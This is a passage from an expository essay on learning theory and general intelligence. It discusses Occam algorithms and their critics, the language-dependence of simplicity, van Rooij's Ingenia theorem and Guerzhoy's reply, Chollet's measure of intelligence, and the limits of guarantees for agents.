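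The reply depends on how the tasks arise. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, assumes that they come from an underlying probability distribution, and gives the example of an environment that contains only face-recognition problems. A bias learned there has a guarantee for recognizing new faces but not fingerprints. The training data of a language model covers far more subjects, but nobody drew them independently from a fixed distribution, and people often want to use the model on problems unlike any in the data. We can learn from past tasks which bias would have worked for them, but not whether the next task will come from the same environment.

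## Whether shortness matters or only the small number of hypotheses

A preference for short descriptions doesn't have to be learned from earlier tasks, so it doesn't depend on the next task resembling them. Many computer scientists have thought that PAC theory justifies this preference. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer and colleagues proved that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the data is a PAC learner. The theorem is accepted, but people disagree about whether the shortness of the rules matters or only the small number of rules the learner chooses from.

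### Occam algorithms

Blumer and colleagues wanted to avoid a computational obstacle. Finding the very shortest rule that fits a sample is NP-hard for many classes, so they asked for less. Suppose a target with a description of ℓ bits labels m examples. An Occam algorithm outputs a rule that fits all m examples and has at most

ℓ^c · m^α

bits, where c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1 are constants. It must also run in polynomial time. With c = 1 and α = 0, the output can be no longer than the target's description. Larger values leave room for rules that are easier to find.

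The condition α < 1 rules out memorization. A table of the whole sample fits any labels, but its length grows in proportion to m. An Occam algorithm's output grows more slowly than the list of labels, so with enough examples the algorithm has to compress the labels.

In the "Occam's Razor" chapter of their textbook, Kearns and Vazirani (1994) describe an Occam algorithm for rules that require several conditions to hold at once. Suppose a doctor has 1,000 yes-or-no test results for each patient, and patients have a disease exactly when five of the tests have particular results. A simple learner starts with all 2,000 possible conditions, one for each result of each test, and deletes every condition that some sick patient fails to meet. It never deletes one of the five true conditions, so the remaining rule fits the sample. There are about 3^1000 rules of this kind, so by the bound for finite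 classes, about 22,000 examples are enough at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

The remaining rule may still contain hundreds of irrelevant conditions. To shorten it, the learner picks the conditions to keep one at a time, always choosing the one that excludes the most remaining healthy patients. The five true conditions together exclude all the healthy patients, so the best choice always excludes at least a fifth of those left. Forty conditions are therefore enough for a sample of up to 7,500 patients. There are at most 2,000^40 such rules, so the bound falls to about 6,200 examples. Finding the shortest rule would reduce it to about 850, but that search is NP-hard in general.

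Kearns and Vazirani call the theorem a formal justification of Occam's principle, "albeit in a restricted setting". Blumer and colleagues had made a similar claim about predicting future observations.

### Long rules with the same guarantee

The proof again uses the union bound for finite classes, because limiting the length of rules also limits how many there can be. Kearns and Vazirani first prove a theorem about learners that choose from a small enough set of rules, then derive the theorem about short rules from it.

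*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (Shalizi, 2010) gives an example in which the rules are few but mostly very long. The learner considers only rules whose serial numbers, in a list of all possible rules, have the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples, n. For n = 1,000 there are 168 such primes, so there are 168 rules. A rule with a true error of 0.02 or more gets all 1,000 examples right with probability at most 0.98^1000, or about 1.7 × 10^−9. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the 168 rules has a true error that high and still gets every example right is at most about 3 × 10^−7.

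The serial numbers for m = 2 and m = 3 are 16 and about 7.6 trillion. If the rules are programs listed in order of length, the program for m = 5 has about 7,300 bits, the one for m = 7 about 2.3 million, and the one for m = 11 almost a trillion. For m = 997, the number of bits has almost 3,000 digits. Yet the guarantee for these rules is the same as for 168 very short programs.

Judea Pearl had made this point in 1978, before Valiant's paper and the theorem on Occam algorithms. As Sterkenburg reports, Pearl derived similar guarantees for sets of simple hypotheses and then remarked that simplicity "was only incidental to the analysis". Any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

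Shalizi's rules arguably aren't complicated, because "the rule with serial number 997^(997^997)" is a short description, and a short program could in principle compute that number and run the corresponding rule. Shalizi notes that a random set of numbers would work as well as the primes. We could also choose 168 programs, each a million bits long, by tossing coins before seeing any data. Almost certainly, none of them would have a much shorter description in the original language, but the bound would still be about 3 × 10^−7.

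Once the list exists, however, eight bits are enough to pick out a rule on it, so all 168 rules are short in a language that includes the list. Any small set of rules that someone fixes in advance is likewise short in some language. Every language has only a few short rules, but which rules those are depends on the language, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer short rules until someone has chosen a language.

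### Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann took the challenge further in 2020 by reversing the preference. If an Occam algorithm considers C hypotheses for inputs of a given length, his "Anti-Occam" algorithm considers the C *most* complex hypotheses instead. The proof depends only on C, so both algorithms need the same number of examples.

The target might not be among the most complex hypotheses, but Herrmann answers that nobody knows in advance whether it is among the simplest either. He argues that both algorithms therefore rely on an unstated assumption that the hypotheses are similar enough for any C of them to include one that fits the sample.

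*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) replies that the Anti-Occam algorithm is ill-posed, because a most complex hypothesis may not exist. A program can always be lengthened by adding instructions that do nothing, so a single function has infinitely many descriptions, and none of them is the longest. Counting only the shortest description of each function would solve this, but finding those descriptions is NP-hard for some classes.

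A class of complex rules has to be huge if it is certain to include the target. Suppose the inputs have 20 bits and the learner knows only that the target takes more than 1,000 bits to describe. Nearly all of the 2^1,048,576 possible functions are that complex, so the bound is about 14.5 million examples, the same useless figure as for the class of all functions.

An Occam algorithm avoids this problem without a similarity assumption, because its length limit, ℓ^c · m^α, is never below ℓ and so always includes the target. A learner that doesn't know ℓ can start with the shortest rules and widen its class until it includes the target. This works because there is a minimum length and only finitely many rules of each length. A learner couldn't start with the longest rules, because there is no maximum length.

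Shalizi has since added a comment to his note saying that he sympathizes with much of the reply but doesn't think it is fair to call Anti-Occam algorithms ill-defined. He thinks they are well defined but, like Occam algorithms, depend on how one represents the hypotheses.

A most complex hypothesis exists if there are finitely many functions and each has a single description, but not if every program counts as a hypothesis. The argument about widening the class is more important, but it doesn't require ordering programs by length. Suppose we list all programs in order of length, then swap each program of up to 100 bits with a different million-bit program. A learner that follows the new list tries the million-bit programs first, but it still reaches every program eventually, with the same guarantee at each position.

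Keinath-Esmail and Louis largely concede this. They write that any other discrete quantity with a lowest value could replace length, and that the faults of the Anti-Occam algorithm don't defeat Herrmann's general argument. They agree with him that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they attribute the original claims about Occam's razor to "decorative prose". Herrmann accepts that a small number of hypotheses isn't enough, because at least one of them has to fit the sample.

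The remaining disagreement is mostly practical. Keinath-Esmail and Louis see length as a convenient way to order hypotheses for someone who knows nothing else about the problem. A designer can program that order in a few lines, whereas a list of 168 arbitrary million-bit programs takes up 21 megabytes. This ease of use is a real advantage, but it doesn't make the order likely to suit the problem.

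### Whether every learner compresses

Herrmann also complained that the theorem shows only that compression is sufficient for learning, when it would be more interesting to know that learning requires compression. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved a partial result of this kind in 1990. They showed that any efficient PAC learner for a class can be turned into an Occam algorithm if the class is closed under exception lists. This roughly means that reversing the labels a rule gives to a few chosen inputs produces another rule in the class that isn't much longer.

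The idea is to let the learner make a few mistakes and then correct them. Suppose its rules take 100/ε bits, the inputs have 100 bits and the sample contains a million examples. We set ε to 0.001 and treat the sample as the whole population, so the learner draws its training examples from it at random. The learner probably returns a rule of 100,000 bits that is wrong on at most 1,000 of the million examples. Listing these exceptions takes up to another 100,000 bits. The corrected rule fits the whole sample and takes at most about 200,000 bits, a fifth of the million bits needed to list the labels. With ε = 1/√m, the total length grows only in proportion to √m, as the definition of an Occam algorithm requires.

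In Board and Pitt's version, the permitted length of the output could depend on δ, the probability of failure. Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed this dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

The result is weaker support for Occam's razor than it may seem, because the learner in the construction need not prefer short rules. Its output compresses the labels because it predicts them well, leaving few exceptions to list. Keinath-Esmail and Louis likewise conclude that the result shows only that an Occam algorithm exists for these classes. It doesn't show that such an algorithm would do better than some other PAC learner.

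### Changing the language

If the choice of language made little difference, shortness could still be an objective property of rules. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity rely here on the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

To prove it, let c be the length of a program for U that interprets V's programs. Placing this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for U that prints x. The same argument works with U and V exchanged.

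Each bit the constant adds to a description raises the number of examples the bound requires by (ln 2)/ε. At ε = 0.05, a constant of 1,000 bits adds about 14,000 examples, so a learner with only 10,000 would lose its guarantee. A 100-kilobyte interpreter would add about 11 million.

Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, calls the theorem "scant comfort" because nothing limits the size of the constant. Any theory, however complex on one machine, is the simplest on some other machine. For example, given any million-bit program P, we can build a machine that runs P if its input begins with 0 and runs the rest of the input as an ordinary program if it begins with 1. P now has a one-bit description, so the number of examples it needs falls from about 14 million to about 106. Every other program becomes one bit longer and needs about 14 more examples. Not every million-bit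 program can have this advantage, and the theorem doesn't determine which ones should.

The way people record the inputs matters too. Poole and Mackworth, in *Limitations*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, consider inputs with three yes-or-no features, x, y and z. The same inputs can also be recorded with three other features:

- a is 1 if an odd number of x, y and z are 1
- b is 1 if exactly one of x and y is 1
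- c is 1 if exactly one of y and z is 1

The new features keep all the information, because x, y and z can be worked out from a, b and c. But the rule "the label is a" is simple in the new features and a parity of all three in the old ones, while "the label is y" is simple in the old features and a parity of all three in the new ones.

Suppose two learners receive the same four examples and each chooses the simplest rule that fits, but one uses the old features and the other the new ones.

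| x y z | a b c | Label | Prediction from "label is y" | Prediction from "label is a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 | unknown | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 | unknown | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | unknown | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 | unknown | 1 | 0 |

In each set of features, only one single-feature rule fits the four examples. The learners choose different rules and disagree about every remaining input.

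Defining a, b and c in terms of x, y and z doesn't make x, y and z the natural features, because someone who had started with a, b and c could define x, y and z in much the same way. For instance, y is 1 if an odd number of a, b and c are 1.

The invariance theorem limits how much a simple recoding can change a rule's length. If a 20-bit program can convert one set of features into the other, the length changes by about 20 bits, and the number of examples needed changes by about 280. But a random shuffle of all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits takes about 19 million bits to describe, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for such an arbitrary recoding.

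Poole and Mackworth aren't alarmed by the dependence on language, because people developed their languages to be useful and often choose data formats that make simple rules work. For example, some learning algorithms that work well on a grid of pixels might fail on a format designed to make a picture sharper as it downloads. This is a reasonable defense of using simplicity in practice. It also means that part of the bias comes from whoever designed the format, and that preferring short rules works partly because that person knew about the problem.

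### Simple classes instead of simple rules

Sterkenburg accepts that learning theory doesn't justify preferring a simple rule over a complicated one, but he thinks it does justify preferring simple hypothesis classes. He measures a class's simplicity by its VC dimension, which doesn't depend on how anyone describes its individual rules.

His argument begins with someone who has some knowledge about a problem and wants a method that works well relative to that knowledge. She can get a PAC guarantee only if she expresses her knowledge as a class of finite VC dimension. A lower dimension gives a better guarantee, so she should choose the simplest class that her knowledge allows.

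The last condition is essential because a class with a single rule has VC dimension 0 and needs no data. Without the condition, the argument would imply that she should always choose one rule and ignore the evidence. Her prior knowledge favors a larger class, because she has to keep every possibility she takes seriously. If she knows too little to settle on one small class, she can use structural risk minimization to choose among several classes based on the sample, but she still has to rank the classes herself.

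Some may dispute calling this a defense of *simplicity*. Vapnik suggested in 1998 that statisticians should perhaps discard Occam's razor as misleading, because he understood it as a preference for fewer parameters. Sterkenburg replies that a class that can fit almost anything is complex in one ordinary sense.

His argument seems sound, and it avoids most objections to Occam algorithms. But it justifies less than most people want from Occam's razor. In the example with recoded features, it gives no reason to prefer the class of rules "x", "y" and "z" over the class "a", "b" and "c", or the reverse, because both have VC dimension 1.

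### Fewer changes of opinion

Kelly instead defends Occam's razor as the way to find the true theory with the fewest changes of opinion. He points out that the PAC theorem would equally support always choosing a rule close to some very long one. He also thinks prediction is the wrong goal, since a false theory can predict well.

His main example is a machine that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. Nobody knows how many it will emit or when it will stop. A scientist has to eventually settle on the right number. If she always gives the number of particles that have appeared so far, she changes her mind at most once for each new particle.

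Now suppose two particles have appeared and another scientist guesses that the total will be three. If no third particle appears, he must eventually switch to two, because otherwise he would never reach the truth if two were the right answer. If a third particle then appears, he has to switch back to three. He has now changed his mind twice, while the first scientist has changed hers once. Every later particle can force both of them to change again, so he never makes up for the extra change.

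Kelly compares the advice to a local resident's directions to the highway. The resident can give every lost driver the same good directions without knowing where any of them lives. Similarly, Occam's razor can be good advice whether or not the truth is simple, and the argument doesn't assume any prior probabilities. *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (Kelly, 2007) extends the argument to other measures of performance, including the number of false answers and the times at which the changes occur.

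The same pattern appears in statistics when small effects take a long time to detect. Kelly describes a standard method for deciding which of two averages differ from zero, in a case where their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. After about 200 observations, the method begins to favor the answer that both are zero. It switches to one nonzero average at about 30,000 observations, and to two only after millions.

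Kelly's notion of simplicity doesn't depend on the language in which theories are stated. One theory is simpler than another if any evidence that fits the simpler theory could still be followed by evidence for the more complex one. For example, the theory that there are two particles is simpler than the theory that there are three, because a third particle could always be detected later, while detecting three rules out there being only two. This is true whatever the numbers are called.

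Kelly says explicitly that his argument doesn't justify Occam's razor for inferring arbitrary computable functions. Any finite stretch of one function's outputs is also the beginning of infinitely many others, whether their programs are longer or shorter, so no function has the special position that "two" has after two particles have been seen. The argument therefore supports starting with fewer particles, causes or parameters, but not a general preference for short programs. It also matters only to someone who minds changing theories. A learner that wants accurate predictions might accept several extra changes of theory if they led to fewer mistakes.

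### What evidence could settle

Separating a learner's error into estimation error and approximation error resolves much of the dispute. The number of hypotheses limits the estimation error, so Shalizi's 168 rules are as good for this purpose as any other 168. The approximation error depends on which hypotheses are included, so shortness could matter a great deal there.

An experiment could test whether shortness itself matters. Before looking at any data, we could take all programs up to some length in an ordinary programming language, and an equally large random selection of much longer ones. Because the two sets are the same size, they would have the same PAC guarantee. We could then count how often each set contains an accurate rule for problems from medicine, physics or commerce. If the short programs did much better, the number of hypotheses couldn't explain the difference. The test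 would need problems that weren't selected because a learner could solve them. Such selection weakens the existing evidence that real data are compressible.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis expect simplicity to matter in this sense. They cite work by Mingard and colleagues in which neural networks learned simple Boolean functions well but did poorly on complex ones, which are the vast majority. They think the main question is then why the data people care about are so simple.

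The result of such an experiment would hold only for the language and problems it used. No theorem can extend the result to the next problem, because in every language, some problems have only long accurate rules. Whether the next problem is one of these depends on the world and on how the data were recorded.

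## What follows for general intelligence from learning alone

The claim that a machine could become generally intelligent by learning alone can mean that it starts with no inductive bias, that nobody builds in knowledge of particular subjects, or that no earlier search, such as evolution, shaped how it learns. The theorems rule out only the first of these claims.

### Three meanings of "learning alone"

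A learner with no bias would have no preference among the rules that fit its data. Some of those rules would give an unseen input one label and some the other, so the learner couldn't predict the label. Every learner that predicts therefore has a bias, whether or not anybody chose it, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every such learner fails on some problem that another learner would solve.

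The bias can be independent of subject matter. Solomonoff's prior contains no facts about chess or medicine, yet a predictor that used it would eventually learn any computable pattern in either. No program can implement that predictor, and every approximation misses some computable patterns. But a general learner only needs to learn the patterns it encounters, and the theorems leave open whether a broad, computable bias is enough for those.

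PAC guarantees also leave open whether a learner needs an evolutionary past. Sample bounds depend on which rules a learner favors, not on how it came to favor them. If a programmer happened to write down the biases that evolution gave humans, the guarantees would be the same. Nobody is likely to do this by luck, so the information has to come from somebody's knowledge, a search or data.

A rough calculation suggests how much data could replace the bias supplied by evolution. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth at most two bits, so it can pass on at most 6.2 billion bits of bias. In the example based on Baxter's model of learning a bias, a learner needed about 27,800 tasks to choose a hypothesis class that took 2,000 bits to describe. For 6.2 billion bits, the same formula gives about 86 billion tasks. This estimate is probably far too high, because much of the genome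 has nothing to do with learning. But the formula also assumes that the learner can search all the possible classes, which no computer could do by enumeration.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim a much stronger result. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they argue that finding one by learning from data is intractable, meaning no method can do it in polynomial time. They are arguing against the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and close.

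They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors or sampling bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Let B be the set of all possible behaviors and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program A of at most K bits such that, with probability at least δ(n),

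Pr[ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, so ε(n) is the program's advantage over guessing. Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. (In a PAC guarantee, δ is a probability of failure and ε an amount of error. Here, δ is a probability of success.)

This is a very low standard. Suppose there are two behaviors in each situation and only one is human-like. With n = 100 and d = 1, Dr. Ingenia's program needs to be right only 51% of the time, and her method needs to find such a program in one attempt out of a hundred.

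### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem van Rooij and colleagues take from Hirahara's work on short programs. The input is a source of examples (x, y), where x has n bits and y is 0 or 1, together with a size limit k. The problem is to decide which of two cases holds. As in Hirahara's theorem, either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1. For δ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, this advantage is at most 2^(−100).

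Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She runs it on the examples, treating x as a situation and y as the behavior, and setting K = k. She tests the resulting program on fresh examples, repeats this many times and looks at the best result. Her method will sometimes find a program noticeably better than guessing if a perfect program exists, but never if no program of that size is better than guessing, so the best result shows which case holds.

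The repetition takes little computation. If a run succeeds with probability 1/100, 459 runs give a 99% chance of at least one success. About 215,000 fresh examples per program are enough to reliably distinguish 51% accuracy from 50%. Under a standard assumption, Hirahara's result implies that no fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so no fast method can solve AI-by-Learning either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

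They conclude from the theorem that any system engineers produce in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys" that seem human only in undemanding tests. They extend the argument to single capacities such as language and perception, because people can use these in an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could efficiently make and join the pieces, they would have an efficient method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

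### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D is the distribution of human behavior in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time.

If D can be any such distribution, the proof works, but it isn't about people. It shows that some rules are easy to compute but infeasible to learn, which researchers have known since Valiant's 1984 paper. If D has to be the distribution of human behavior, the reduction fails, because a method that learns from human data might not work at all on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance. Such a method could exist without contradicting Hirahara's result.

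Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behavior" in the proof with "labels in ImageNet", a large image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also show that learning to classify these images is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ImageNet has a fixed size, while intractability concerns what happens as problems grow. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this objection. The task is to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. This is easy for images of any size, but the argument would still classify it as intractable.

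He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because the general problem is NP-hard. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is NP-hard in general but easy if every clause has at most two terms. Human behavior also has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, for instance, and people rarely produce strings of random letters. Nobody has shown that this structure makes human behavior easy to learn, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that learning it remains hard.

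For the same reason, Guerzhoy rejects their claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make her problem easier than the real one, but having to succeed on every distribution could make it much harder.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behavior precisely and show that it is hard to learn. One could argue this by pointing out that people can carry out encryption and other algorithms whose outputs are hard to predict. Guerzhoy replies that they usually need pen and paper to do so. If the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave them out, the problem may no longer be interesting, because we can infer little about a learner's intelligence from its failure to predict messages encrypted with a secret random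 key.

He also suggests that learning would be easier if the training data contained code for the algorithms people use, but this helps only to a point. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, a language model that had almost certainly seen code for the SHA-256 hash function still failed to recognize its outputs.

Inductive bias is a further obstacle to repairing the existing proof, although Guerzhoy doesn't consider it the proof's error. Convolutional networks learn images well because their design suits images. A proof about AGI would have to show that no learner has a bias that suits human behavior in the same way. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find such a bias, but that wouldn't prove that none exists.

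The obstacle looks even harder to overcome when D is a single fixed distribution. Suppose some program of K bits imitates people well. A "learner" that ignores its data and prints that program solves the problem immediately. Complexity theory can't exclude this learner, because intractability results concern methods that must work on infinitely many problems. The practical question is whether anybody can find the program, or a bias that leads to it. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that this search is also intractable, but they would need a proof about that particular search.

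The size limit K also matters. Van Rooij and colleagues interpret it as the memory available to Dr. Ingenia, and say she can always buy more. But the problems in Hirahara's proof are hard only because the program has to be nearly as short as possible, so buying more memory could make them easy.

The theorem also does not imply that human-like AI needs an astronomical number of examples, although van Rooij and colleagues suggest that it does. If each situation has one right behavior and some one-gigabyte program always produces it, the bound for finite classes gives about 111 billion examples for 95% accuracy. That is a lot of data, but the obstacle would be finding the program. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but engineers rely on such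 assumptions in practice.

The theorem's low standard also creates a difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues, who write that existing systems fail to meet it. A language model that chooses the next word from 50,000 candidates agrees with human writers far more often than once in 50,000 attempts. This shows that beating chance on real human data is feasible at the lengths of text that current models handle, though not that the model's behavior is human-like in any deeper sense.

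Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case when they reject the claim that AGI is inevitable, because nobody has a learning method guaranteed to reach it. Guerzhoy agrees. An engineer could still think AGI likely without a guarantee, just as people expected networks to improve at recognizing images before any theorem explained why.

Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) repeats the criticism and doesn't mention an answer from van Rooij and colleagues. It sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve. The limit may be that human-level language is impossible or infeasible to compute, that networks can't represent it, or that they can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly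 many of the arguments are really about learning. For example, Yann LeCun argues that intelligence requires an internal model of the world. Large networks can probably represent such a model, so the dispute is about whether they can learn one from text.

### Evolution as evidence

The same paper uses evolution to question whether producing human-level intelligence could be intractable. The Earth is a physical system that produced humans. If no efficient physical process could do this, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened. Guerzhoy thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be more reasonable than believing in such an event.

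A third possibility follows from his own reply to van Rooij and colleagues. Producing intelligent organisms could be hard in general but feasible under the conditions on Earth. Evolution only had to find one solution in one environment, and that solution didn't have to match any particular design.

Evolution is good evidence that a physical search can produce a general learner, but not that one can arise without such a search, because every known case of human-level intelligence came from one. Training a large network is also a search, though over very different material. Whether it counts as "learning alone" depends on whether the claim is about the trained network or the whole process that produced it.

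### Generality and the choice of tasks

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim of general intelligence is meaningless until the tasks are specified. Under this definition, a system is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ over them, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and data. The system must satisfy nine conditions. Breadth, for example, requires it to perform adequately on tasks drawn from μ with probability at least 1 − δ. Other conditions require it to adapt to new tasks, benefit from earlier ones and combine its skills.

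His proof that generality is relative is simple. A system that does well on one task and badly on another passes if μ always selects the easy task and fails if μ always selects the hard one. If μ can be any distribution, the system's worst average performance is its performance on its worst task.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in μ can destroy generality, but his proof doesn't establish this. It adds a task on which the system fails and gives that task a probability greater than δ. Suppose δ is 5% and the system fails on 1% of tasks. A change that shifts at most four percentage points of probability can raise the failure rate to at most 5%. A system with some margin therefore remains general under small changes, though not under large ones.

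Under a further theorem, no program can always determine from a system's code whether it is an AGI. Majumdar concludes that a system can't reliably improve itself by certifying that its successors are general. But a successor doesn't need this kind of certificate, because the system can test it on randomly drawn tasks instead. A successor that fails on more than 5% of tasks has less than a 1% chance of passing all 90 tasks in a random sample. This test still requires knowing μ.

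Defenders of Solomonoff induction think the idea of general intelligence is coherent even without specifying particular tasks. Rathmanner and Hutter regard Solomonoff's prior as universal because it applies to any problem of induction. They compare it with Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. They think intelligence may just be the best possible induction combined with the best possible decisions. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, combines the two by predicting with Solomonoff's prior and choosing the actions with the highest expected reward.

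In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a measure. They add up an agent's weighted performance in every computable environment, halving an environment's weight for each bit in its shortest description. An agent scores well if it succeeds in many simple environments, even if it fails in some complicated ones.

Weighting tasks by simplicity answers the charge of incoherence, but it does so by choosing a weighting, as Majumdar says one must. The remaining disagreement is whether this weighting is special or just another choice. It covers far more than any list of practical tasks, but it also depends on the language used to describe the environments, and that dependence is more serious for an agent than for a predictor.

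### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) accepts that every learner has a bias and proposes taking that bias into account when measuring intelligence. He argues that skill alone is a poor measure, because an engineer can produce any amount of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. For example, a chess program that beats every human may be unable to learn checkers.

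Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights and averages, a system's score on a task is

skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system already has when it starts the task, and Chollet measures them by how much they shorten the shortest program that solves the task. Experience is the relevant information the system receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that even the best use of the training data does not determine. The overall score is an average over a stated range of tasks.

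If two systems reach the same skill on the same puzzles, one after ten examples and the other after a million, the first gets a higher score unless it started with much more built in. A rat that learns to avoid a taste after a single illness would score lower than its learning speed suggests, because it inherited much of the solution.

Chollet's formula fits the learning theorems well. They imply that a learner needs some mixture of bias and data, and the formula counts both against the learner's score. It also turns the dispute about "learning alone" into a question of how small the priors are, instead of whether there are any. The exact score depends on Kolmogorov complexity, though, so no program can compute it in general.

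Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. He tried to limit the knowledge the puzzles require to things people understand early in life, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and the idea that agents have goals. This makes the required priors explicit, but a system can still use others.

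### Agents that change their own data

These puzzles all have a fixed set of examples, but an agent that acts in the world partly determines what it observes next. When its behavior changes, the distribution of its data changes too, and a PAC guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose a network learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver, and errs in 1% of the situations the driver encounters. If its mistakes didn't affect the situations it met later, it would make an average of one mistake in 100 decisions. But a mistake may take the car somewhere the driver never went, such as the edge of the road. In the worst case, the network then gets every later decision wrong, and the expected number of mistakes rises to about 37. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of decisions.

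A program that solved AI-by-Learning would have the same weakness. Its examples come from situations that people get into, so its guarantee wouldn't cover situations produced by its own earlier behavior. In the driving example, engineers can let the network drive, ask the human what to do in the places it reaches, and retrain it on the answers. This works if an expert is available and the early mistakes aren't fatal.

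Acting can also prevent an agent from discovering its mistakes. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If it wrongly rejects everybody in some town, it will never get the repayment data that would reveal the error, however many loans it makes elsewhere. A guarantee for its predictions about the applicants it accepts would still hold.

A bad prior can do permanent harm. A predictor that starts with Solomonoff's prior in an unhelpful language makes a limited number of extra mistakes, because it receives the same data whatever it predicts. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such guarantee. They construct a prior under which any departure from a given policy probably leads to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI expects some reward from the policy, it follows it and never learns that the prior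 was wrong about the alternatives. This works for almost any policy, so the choice of language can permanently determine what the agent does.

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002 that an agent can learn to act almost optimally in an environment with a finite number of states, in time polynomial in that number and a few other quantities. The agent explores states it doesn't know well until it has tried each action often enough. This exploration is impractical when the number of states is extremely large, and dangerous when a single action can do lasting damage.

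Landgrebe and Smith (2026) conclude in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible because intelligent behavior takes place in open-ended, non-ergodic environments. In a non-ergodic process, early events can permanently close off some possibilities and open others, so even a long record of the past doesn't reflect all possible events in the right proportions, as it would in an ergodic process.

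Non-ergodicity is a serious problem for any guarantee that relies on a fixed distribution, but it doesn't prove impossibility, since Solomonoff's error bound applies to non-ergodic processes as long as some program describes them. Landgrebe and Smith must also show that no achievable model can capture human behavior. They reject the reply that computers can simulate every physical process and that neural networks can approximate almost any function. Even if that reply were correct and a suitable program existed, a learner would still have to find it.

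### What scores on ARC-AGI-3 can show

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, puts systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and they have to discover the rules and the goal by trying different actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all of the environments. At the test's release in March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1%.

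A score on such a test depends on both the model and its harness, the software that passes observations to the model, records what has happened and carries out the model's actions. A better harness can raise the score even if the model has learned nothing new. Some of the useful bias may therefore come from engineers, even if it isn't specific to particular games.

A high score is good evidence that a bias sufficient for such environments exists and that engineers can find it. It counts against any general argument that learned systems must fail when they have to explore and work out a goal for themselves, and it makes the failures of earlier systems weaker evidence of a permanent limit. It doesn't refute the Ingenia Theorem, which is a correct statement about arbitrary distributions.

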